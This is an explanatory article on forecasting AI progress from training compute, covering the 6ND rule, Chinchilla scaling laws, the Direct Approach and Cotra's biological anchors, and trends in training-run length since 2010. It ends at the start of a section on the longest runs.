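# Scaling-law forecasts of AI progress and the length of training runs

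## Training runs, compute and scaling laws

Scaling-law forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, often that of a human professional, from the amount of computation used to make them. The forecaster uses formulas fitted to results from smaller systems to estimate how much computation a system of that ability would need, then estimates when some developer will be able to use that much. To supply the computation, developers must buy, house and power chips, then run them for weeks or months. The length of a training run therefore affects both how much computation a model receives and when anyone can use it.

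### What happens in a training run

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. In Llama 3, the model family Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a token covers about four characters of English on average. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures the model's error, and it is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually followed. Training software takes a batch of text, calculates which way each parameter should move to lower the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in a step called an update, and goes on to the next batch.

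A training run is the continuous process of fitting a model's parameters, from the first update to the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. It began with 4 million tokens per update, soon doubled that, and doubled it again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. That works out to a little over a million updates, each of which could start only after the previous one finished.

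Most of this work is pre-training, in which the model only predicts the next token. Towards the end of Llama 3's pre-training, Meta used about 800 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents, so that it could take in 128,000 tokens at once instead of 8,000. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Llama 3 went through six rounds of training on example answers and on pairs of answers in which one was better. Many developers also use reinforcement learning at this stage. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Meta mostly avoided it for Llama 3, saying that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

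### From chips to days

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, which the field abbreviates as FLOP. There are two ways to count it. One starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training actually achieves. It stays well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The other count starts from the model, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

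C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. The rule holds for dense models, where every parameter takes part in processing every token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found differences of at most 10%.

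The two counts should agree, and for well-documented models they nearly do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of machine-learning models, estimates the training compute of Meta's earlier Llama 2 70B both ways. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 40% gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and 6ND gives 8.4 × 10²³.

For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. Meta used up to 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at a utilisation of 38 to 43%. NVIDIA puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used. At 40% utilisation the cluster performs about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run should take 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days.

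Epoch AI records an 89-day training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, three weeks longer than the estimated 68 days of useful training. Several overlapping factors could explain the gap. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time; at exactly 90%, 68 days of useful training would take about 75 days in total. A single failed chip can force the entire job to restart, and Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of the run, 419 of them unplanned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused most of the unplanned interruptions.

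The cluster also did not run at full size throughout, since one of the configurations Meta lists for the run has only 8,192 chips. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's figures, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, or 78 days on 16,384 chips. Each day at half size adds half a day, so three weeks on the smaller configuration would stretch 78 days to 89. Epoch's training time also covers all phases, including post-training, while the formula's 15.6 trillion tokens cover only pre-training. It is uncertain how much each of these causes contributed to the extra days. In this one example, the formula gives a minimum, and the run took about 30% longer.

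The most important point for the forecasts is that a larger model does not by itself need a longer run. Training time equals compute divided by the useful speed of the cluster, so ten times the compute on ten times as many chips, at the same utilisation, takes the same time. Epoch's records support this. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 95 days and an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP; xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 90 days and about 17 times the compute. *Compute-intensive models*, an older copy of Epoch's database, lists 100,000 H100s for Grok 3 and 25,000 chips of the previous generation, each about a third as fast, for GPT-4. The increases in chip count and speed together account for a factor of nearly 13. The compute figures are rough (the older copy puts Grok 3's a third higher, and the range for GPT-4 spans a factor of five), but no plausible correction would imply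 that training time rose by anything like the same factor as compute.

Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3, which took two weeks to train in 2020, would take under two hours on xAI's Colossus supercomputer. However, GPT-3's training may not have been able to use that many chips, because beyond some point additional chips stop doing useful work.

Within that limit, developers largely choose how long to train. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a compute budget as the number of chips available and how long the developer wants to use them. Developers have chosen longer training runs, with durations growing by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010 by Epoch's count, but the growth in model size did not make this necessary.

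### The scaling laws

By the 6ND rule, training a large model on little text can take the same compute as training a small one on a lot, so a developer with a fixed budget has to balance model size against data. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its parameters, data or compute, began as a way to choose that balance, and forecasters later adopted them.

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) showed that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, so each doubling of the model's size lowers the loss by a roughly constant percentage. They also concluded, in Hoffmann and colleagues' summary, that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Much of the field followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG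 had 530 billion, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and came to a different answer. They estimated the best split in three ways, one of which was to fit this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. Their sum is the reducible loss. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

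The best split minimises L with 6ND fixed at the available compute, C. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so a little extra compute would reduce the loss equally whether it went to a larger model or more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the best D as C^(α/(α+β)), and the ratio of tokens to parameters as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the ratio stays constant. With the fitted values, it rises by about 25% for each tenfold increase in compute. All three methods give nearly equal growth rates for N and D, so ten times the compute should go into a model roughly three times larger, trained on roughly three times as much text.

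Gopher followed the older advice and was trained on too little text for its size. The fitted formula gives it a parameter penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.25, so more text could have improved it far more than more parameters. DeepMind then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 for parameters and 0.16 for data, a total of 0.24 compared with about 0.30 for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

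Kaplan and colleagues went wrong mainly in how they scheduled training. Training software makes smaller and smaller updates as a run proceeds, on a schedule that the developer fixes in advance, and a model does best when the schedule ends at the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. Those losses were worse than a run planned for the shorter length would have achieved. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the best split between model size and data appears to shift somewhat with scale.

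*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed the data behind the 2022 paper's formula, refitted it and got substantially different coefficients. The published coefficients do not fit the reconstructed data adequately. This casts less doubt on the rule of equal growth than on the formula, because the 2022 paper's other two methods support the rule without assuming any formula for the loss. The coefficients matter more for forecasting, however. Even within the 2022 paper, the ideal compute budget for a model of 10 trillion parameters is 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the method based directly on training curves and 8.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the fitted formula, more than six times as much.

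Scaling laws are generally weakest at extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers fitted the formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data and used it to predict runs at 50 times the compute. The formula fits the full dataset well, but its predictions grew worse as the compute gap widened. Meta had more success with Llama 3. From runs of at most 10²² FLOP, it forecast the 405B model's score on a benchmark of science questions, at nearly four orders of magnitude more compute, and the forecast was only slightly low. However, Meta was forecasting for its own data and had its larger Llama 2 models to help predict the score from the loss.

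Both laws and the refit are best read as the origin of the forecasting method, since developers no longer follow the recipe closely. Meta's own fit called for 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, about 41 tokens per parameter, or double Chinchilla's ratio. The ratio is much higher for small models. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users will spend extra on training to get a smaller model that is cheap to run.

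Many newer models also use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. They send each token through only part of the network, so N in the 6ND rule must count only the active parameters. Trinity Large, another model in the *ÜberWeb* list, has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Neither law covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model to succeed at a task rather than to reduce next-token loss.

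### Three clocks

Discussions of how long AI training takes often conflate the number of training tokens, chip-hours and calendar time, which need separate names. When Hoffmann and colleagues write that models should train for longer, they mean on more tokens. Chinchilla was trained on more tokens than Gopher but used the same compute, so on the same hardware it need not have taken more days. In Meta's figures for Llama 3.1, "training time" means chip-hours, of which the run used 30.84 million over about three months.

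Run duration is the calendar time from the first update to the final checkpoint, which was about 89 days for Llama 3.1 405B by Epoch's count, including post-training. Project length is the time a developer takes to produce a model, from planning and equipping the cluster, through trial runs and training, to testing and release. The arrival date is the day any developer's system first shows a given capability.

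Doubling the number of chips halves the time a given training run takes, but the whole project gets longer if the second half of the cluster takes another year to build. Running the same cluster for 120 days instead of 90 delays the model by a month and provides a third more compute. The longer run may still produce a capability sooner, if that capability needed the extra compute and the alternative was to wait for a bigger cluster.

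## How much compute human-level performance would need

Scaling laws do not directly show how much compute a capability needs, because nobody knows what loss a model would have when it could do a scientist's or a programmer's job. Forecasters mainly use two methods to address this. In the Direct Approach, they estimate how low the loss must be before readers can no longer tell the model's writing from a person's. In the biological anchors method, they use the human brain as a guide to the model's size, then estimate the compute needed to train it. They use both methods to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

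### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a professional's, the model is at least as good at the work as the professional. In the paper's example, a grandmaster needs an average of 250 moves to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the program probably plays at grandmaster level or above. The paper defines a model's k-performance as the average number of samples the expert needs to tell the difference, where a sample is a move in chess or a token in writing.

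In the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, E, the loss that no model can remove, is the entropy of human text. By a standard result in information theory, the reducible loss is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

The divergence also sets how fast a judge can gather evidence. Imagine an ideal judge who knows the exact probability of every token under both the human distribution and the model's, and who divides the first by the second for each token in a text. The logarithms of these ratios add up. If a person wrote the text, the total rises on average by the divergence with every token. (If the model wrote it, the total falls at a rate set by the reverse divergence, which scaling laws do not supply.) A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. The unit is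 the nat, which measures information in natural logarithms. Roughly, then:

tokens needed = 2.2 / reducible loss per token

Chinchilla has a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats per token, so the ideal judge would need about nine tokens, or seven words, to recognise its writing.

No human reader is that good, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the judge's evidence by a slowdown factor, which in effect assumes that people notice only a fixed fraction of the clues. They propose measuring this factor by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to decide both quickly and accurately. Without such data, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* relies on a poll of Epoch staff, which gave a median slowdown of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. At a slowdown of 53, a human judge would need about 470 tokens, or 350 words, of Chinchilla's writing to decide.

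The table extends the example using Hoffmann's fit, with the model and its training text each growing tenfold for every hundredfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a human judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 0.247 | 9 | 470 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.124 | 18 | 940 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.062 | 35 | 1,900 |
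| 5.9 × 10²⁹ | 0.032 | 70 | 3,700 |
| 5.9 × 10³¹ | 0.016 | 137 | 7,300 |

If a developer splits compute C optimally between model size and training data, the length of text that passes for human grows as C^(αβ/(α+β)), or about C^0.15 with Hoffmann's exponents. Using 100 times the compute halves the reducible loss, which only doubles this length. Making the text ten times longer takes about 3 million times the compute.

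The answer therefore depends heavily on how long the text has to be. Epoch AI uses the length of a scientific paper, because AI that could write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably be transformative. It estimates that a typical paper is 5,600 tokens long. By the calculation above, text of that length requires roughly 10³¹ FLOP. But Epoch's range for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 21,000 tokens, requires close to 10³⁵ FLOP.

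The choice of fit matters nearly as much. Besiroglu later led the 2024 refit of Hoffmann's data, which gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.16 nats instead of 0.25, and the indistinguishable length grows as C^0.18. The 5,600-token paper then needs about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 200 times less than before, and the 21,000-token text needs about 10³², nearly a thousand times less. The value of E is a deeper problem, because a model must come within about 0.02 nats of the entropy of human text to pass for human over 5,600 tokens, and the two fits' estimates of that entropy differ by 0.13 nats.

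Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound, because a model can be excellent at a task and still easy to tell from a person, as Go programs are, and because developers may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than closely imitating human writing. The bound holds only if the scaling law continues and the guesses about text length and human judges are about right.

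Epoch AI turns the bound into a central estimate in two steps. It first reduces the probability of requirements near 10²⁵ FLOP, because models of that size existed and were not transformative. Then it moves every requirement closer to 10²⁵, keeping five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so that 10³² becomes 10³⁰. The five-sevenths figure is a judgement, and it contributes to the model's median arrival date of 2029. Estimates from supporters of the method also vary widely. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022 and a hard upper bound of 10⁴⁰. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a reply defending the approach gives a central estimate of 10³² with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

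### Biological anchors

Barnett and Besiroglu developed their method partly as an alternative to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra assumes that a model doing about as much computation as the brain could match human abilities, given enough training, and then estimates how much training it would need. This means she doesn't have to determine what loss is low enough. Scott Alexander explains the steps in *Biological Anchors*, a long summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

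Cotra's estimate starts with the brain's computing speed, which an earlier Open Philanthropy report by Joe Carlsmith put between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The middle of that range matches a simple calculation in which the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses each handle about one spike a second, and each spike counts as about one operation. Cotra then compared products of evolution with their engineered counterparts and allowed for AI being ten times less efficient than the brain. This gives a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and, at about ten operations per parameter, has 10¹⁵ parameters.

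Next, Cotra used scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train such a model at H × 10³⁰ FLOP. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds (seconds of experience at a human pace) the model must go through before it finds out how well it did. A model that predicts the next token gets feedback almost at once, so its H is about 1. It would still need 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, or about 3 million years. If a model can learn to run a company only by running companies and seeing whether they succeed, feedback takes years and the compute needed rises in proportion. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons, which Astral Codex Ten rounds to 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP.

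Three other anchors skip some or all of these steps:

- A human childhood, at 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, comes to 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Evolution comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP, from 10¹⁶ seconds of animals with neurons, 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ operations a second for each. Nearly all of these animals are nematode worms.
- The genome anchor treats the human genome as a model of 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters that learns over a long horizon, and gives about 10³³ FLOP.

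Cotra put a weight of 20% on the short horizon, 30% on the medium, 15% on the long, 5% on childhood, and 10% each on evolution and the genome. Combining these weights with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and gave 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040. Much of the change came from a lower requirement. The original target was a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do. By 2022 Cotra thought it would be enough to automate most of machine-learning research, because such systems could then speed up the rest. That would take a smaller model and probably a shorter horizon, since code is plentiful and shows most of the reasoning behind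 it. Cotra also gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain.

The discovery that models should train on more text raised Cotra's estimate of the compute needed and lowered the Direct Approach's. Cotra had fixed the size of the model and assumed that training data should grow as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. Under Hoffmann's rule that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion, a brain-sized model needs more compute to train. The Direct Approach fixes the loss instead, and a better division of compute between parameters and text reduces the compute needed to reach any given loss. Commenters on the update found it odd that learning to train more efficiently should push a forecast later. This happens because the forecast treats brain size as a requirement, when a smaller model with more training might do as well.

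### What became of the 2020 forecast

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, defends the structure of Cotra's report and attributes its late date mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a fixed result. Cotra had expected AI to keep improving mainly through more compute, and forecast spending and chip prices well. For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match an older system had halved every 16 months, and assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because it seemed a harder problem. The resulting estimate was about 30% a year, while later data from Epoch put the figure at about 200%. Cotra also left out the growing length of training runs, a smaller error that also made the forecast too late.

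Effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 10.7-fold a year, whereas the forecast had assumed 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Putting Epoch's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model moves its median from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour because 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect, but agreement with other forecasts is only weak support.

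The retrospective also argues that the stranger anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that averaging removes random error but does not help when the process producing the estimates is not grounded in reality. It argues that the other anchors deserve suspicion too if they were chosen by someone willing to count the computation of nematodes. A comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* makes a narrower criticism of the allowance for AI being less efficient than the brain, which Cotra took from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contain almost no information about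 the algorithms of 2020.

The critics are right that the forecast's structure does not show that its anchors are correct. But errors in the anchors shift the forecast date less than they seem to, because effective compute grows exponentially. A thousandfold increase takes about three years if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, and more than five years if it grows by a factor of 3.6.

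The retrospective also dismisses the shortest horizon, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not transformative. This confuses H, which is how long a model waits for feedback in training, with the length of the tasks the model can do. A model that learned from quick feedback may still be able to do long tasks. The short-horizon anchor is a prediction of what about 10³⁰ FLOP would produce with 2020 methods, and no run has used that much. Some forecasters now estimate compute requirements without using the brain as a reference. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model for estimating the effective compute needed to automate coding from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can already complete.

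### Barak's estimate

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak made a simpler calculation. Barak supposed that scaling up language models would be enough to produce an above-average worker in many remote jobs, and asked how large the model would have to be. A rough guess based on the brain's size gave 100 trillion parameters. Matching experts on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, seemed to require at least ten times the half-trillion parameters of Google's PaLM. Barak settled on an estimate of 10 to 100 trillion.

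The training text should grow with the model, so a model 100 times larger costs 10,000 times as much to train. If GPT-3, which Barak rounded to 100 billion parameters, cost $5 million to train, a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $50 billion and one with 100 trillion would cost $5 trillion, at 2022 prices. Barak thought a system costing more than $100 billion might never be built. Running the 10-trillion-parameter model would cost another $100 to $1,000 per hour of simulated work, and running the larger one would cost ten times that.

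Barak doubted that size alone would be enough, because small errors build up over a long task. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% the chance rises to 82%, but the last few points of reliability are usually the hardest to gain. Later evidence has weakened this objection. According to Astral Codex Ten, measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showed models in early 2026 completing tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. Models can check and correct their work, so errors do not have to accumulate as the calculation assumes.

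### Loss, capability and the limits of human text

The most basic objection to the Direct Approach is that loss does not directly measure capability. Average loss weights every token equally, while whether a proof or program works may depend on a few tokens. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting names and turns of phrase without reasoning any better.

One reply is that the loss has to be very low. Near the entropy of human text, the easy improvements have already been made, and a judge can still detect a model that loses track of an argument. The allowance for human judges weakens this reply. With a slowdown of 53, the model passes at a length 53 times greater than an ideal judge would need to detect it, so detectable differences remain, and the method doesn't show whether they are differences of style or substance. A convincing paper can also be unsound, since the text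 alone may not reveal whether anyone did the experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools and unlimited time, which would solve this problem, but then the slowdown estimated for ordinary readers no longer applies.

The evidence linking loss to ability is encouraging within a single family of models, as in Meta's forecast for Llama 3. The link is less regular over a wider range. In the BIG-bench results that Barak discusses, scores on some tasks rose by about four points for each tenfold increase in parameters, then rose much faster in the PaLM models. A forecast based on the smaller models would have greatly overestimated the size needed for higher scores. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that their method had not been tested, and suggest applying it to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute needed for mastery is already known.

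The 10³¹ FLOP estimate also extends Hoffmann's curve to about ten million times Chinchilla's compute, and it is doubtful that the fit holds that far. At that scale the formula calls for around 6 quadrillion tokens, about 160 times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. Video, audio and machine-generated text could supply more, but the fit does not describe them. Barnett and Besiroglu also treat language as statistically uniform, with no dependence on the distant past, and note that real language is not like this. If a model writing a book forgets the first chapter, evidence that it is not human will build up faster in the tenth, and the table above will overstate how long its writing can pass as human. In favor of the extrapolation, Cotra's *Two-year update* observes that deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022 but did not, and Astral Codex Ten finds that the scaling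 laws had mostly held as of 2026. This record is much stronger evidence about the next few orders of magnitude of compute than about the next seven.

The Direct Approach does not imply that a model trained on human writing can never do better than people. Being indistinguishable from experts is sufficient in its argument, but is not an upper limit. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A paper may report in one line a result that took months to obtain, and a model that could reliably predict that line would need some other way of finding the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, whether or not the method resembles a person's. If this works broadly, transformative ability could require much less compute than close imitation does.

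A requirement stated only in training compute leaves out the compute a model uses while working. A commenter on Barak's post pointed out in 2022 that a smaller model can match a larger one by producing many attempts or reasoning at greater length. Different combinations of training and running compute could therefore reach the same level of performance, so there is no single threshold. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that using more compute at run time explains much of the recent speed-up, and that Cotra's model could not accommodate this sort of change.

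### The estimates beside today's largest runs

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may exist. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days to train its September 2026 flagship, but gives no compute total. If those chips ran at the speed of an H100 with 40% utilisation, the run would have used 3 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With chips 2.5 times as fast, about the speed of NVIDIA's next generation, it would have used between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

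The table compares the estimates with Grok 4. Barak gave costs in dollars, so the compute figures for that exercise come from the 6ND rule at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Estimate | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, human childhood | 10²⁴ | 0.002 |
| Barak, 10 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 24 |
| Direct Approach, 5,600 tokens, refit | 5 × 10²⁸ | 100 |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 2,000 |
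| Barak, 100 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 2,400 |
| Direct Approach, 5,600 tokens, Hoffmann's fit | 10³¹ | 20,000 |
| Direct Approach, 21,000 tokens, refit | 8 × 10³¹ | 160,000 |
| Cotra, medium horizon or genome | 10³³ | 2 million |
| Direct Approach, 21,000 tokens, Hoffmann's fit | 8 × 10³⁴ | 160 million |
| Cotra, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 2 billion |
| Cotra, evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |

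Only the childhood anchor has clearly failed, since many models have passed 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming transformative. Models are closer to the other estimates than they look, because each estimate assumes the algorithms of its time. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as Epoch's figure implies, the compute used to train Grok 4, released in 2025, was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a tenth of the short-horizon requirement in Cotra's 2020 report. With 2022 algorithms, it was equivalent to a little over 10²⁸ FLOP, about a quarter of the lowest figure from the Direct Approach, which dates from that year.

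## How long training runs have taken since 2010

Training runs have become longer since 2010, but their length has grown far more slowly than the compute they use. AlexNet, the image classifier that revived interest in neural networks in 2012, took five and a half days to train. The largest language models of 2023 to 2025 each took about three months. Among large language models, nearly all the increase came between 2020 and early 2023, and published durations have barely changed since.

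### Two fitted trends

Epoch AI finds that the training duration of notable models has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, which doubles it in just under four years. Notable models are those that are highly cited, state of the art on a recognised benchmark, historically important or widely used, and the sample excludes fine-tuned versions of existing models. It finds faster growth among frontier language models since 2020, at a factor of 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), which doubles duration in about two years. A model counts as frontier here if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and 38 such models have an estimated duration.

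For the frontier figure, Epoch fits a straight line to the logarithm of duration:

ln(days) = a + b × publication date in years

A slope b corresponds to a yearly growth factor of e^b, so a slope of 0.34 means that durations grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch calculates the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample at random from the same models, allowing repeats, and fitting the line again. It does this many times and takes the middle 90% of the slopes as the interval. The interval shows how much the result depends on which models happen to be in the sample. It doesn't account for systematic errors in the recorded durations or for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong shape.

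The two samples give different slopes mainly because they contain different kinds of model. The notable models include systems for vision, speech, biology, games and robotics, many of them too small to need months of training. In 2023, the durations range from about 45 minutes for Swift, a robotics system, to 272 days for DreamerV3, which learns to play games. Some early runs were also long, such as the 21 days a Johns Hopkins University language model took in 2010. Long early runs and short later ones both make the slope shallower.

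The frontier sample leaves out the small recent models and begins in 2020, the year of GPT-3, which took only 15 days to train. Models in other areas of AI had already trained for longer. Google's JFT image model took 60 days in 2017, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took 44 days in 2019. Part of the frontier trend therefore comes from language models catching up with other models. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in training compute, which grew 9.5-fold a year among notable language models between mid-2017 and May 2024. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models in other areas of AI.

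A different selection of runs can remove the trend. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, an analysis from 2023, began with 746 runs and kept 95, mostly because the others had no recorded duration. The average length of the 95 runs showed no trend over time. The longest run of each year tended to get longer, but the data covered many more runs from 2019 to 2022 than from earlier years, and a larger sample is more likely to include a very long run. An Epoch researcher later commented on the post that better data showed growth of about 30% a year among notable models over the last decade. The broad samples therefore support estimates from no growth to a factor of 1.3 a year, so 1.2 is best treated as a rough figure.

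### Longer until GPT-4, then level

The table gives Epoch's figures for AlexNet and six large language models. The last column divides compute by duration to give the average compute per day.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Duration (days) | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 | 8.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 2.1 × 10²² |
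| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |

Longer training contributed more than bigger clusters to the growth in compute between GPT-3 and PaLM. PaLM's run lasted more than four times as long as GPT-3's, while Google's cluster did only about twice as much work per day as OpenAI's. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, compute rose about 17-fold, or 4.3-fold a year, even though the run was five days shorter.

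Two other language models in Epoch AI's list used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral Large trained for 104 days and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B for 92. All six models above that level took between 89 and 104 days, even though the largest used about 30 times as much compute as the smallest.

Training duration nearly doubled each year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and then stopped rising. From GPT-3 to Grok 3, it rose sixfold in 4.7 years, or by an average factor of 1.46 a year, which is close to Epoch's estimate. A line fitted through the six language models in the table gives a growth factor of 1.45 a year, but this falls to 1.1 without GPT-3. Epoch's estimate is less sensitive to any one model because it uses 38, but its single growth rate still averages the rise and the plateau.

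Epoch projects that the longest training runs will reach 8.6 months, its median estimate of the longest run worth doing, in May 2027. As a rough check, dividing by 1.4 for each earlier year gives about 65 days when GPT-4 came out and about 120 days when Grok 3 did. GPT-4 took a month longer than this trend gives, and Grok 3 took a month less. For September 2026, the trend gives a little over 200 days, but Infobae reports 90 to 120 days for GPT-6 Astra, released that month. If Infobae is right, the plateau in run length has lasted three and a half years.

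The 1.4 figure is a fair average for the period since 2020, but it probably overstates how fast durations are growing now. The evidence for the plateau is thin too, since it consists of six models and a news report. A single unannounced 200-day run would weaken it further.

### The longest runs

Several runs took much longer than 100 days. Most of them used far less compute than the models that took 90 days, because long runs are often done on small clusters.

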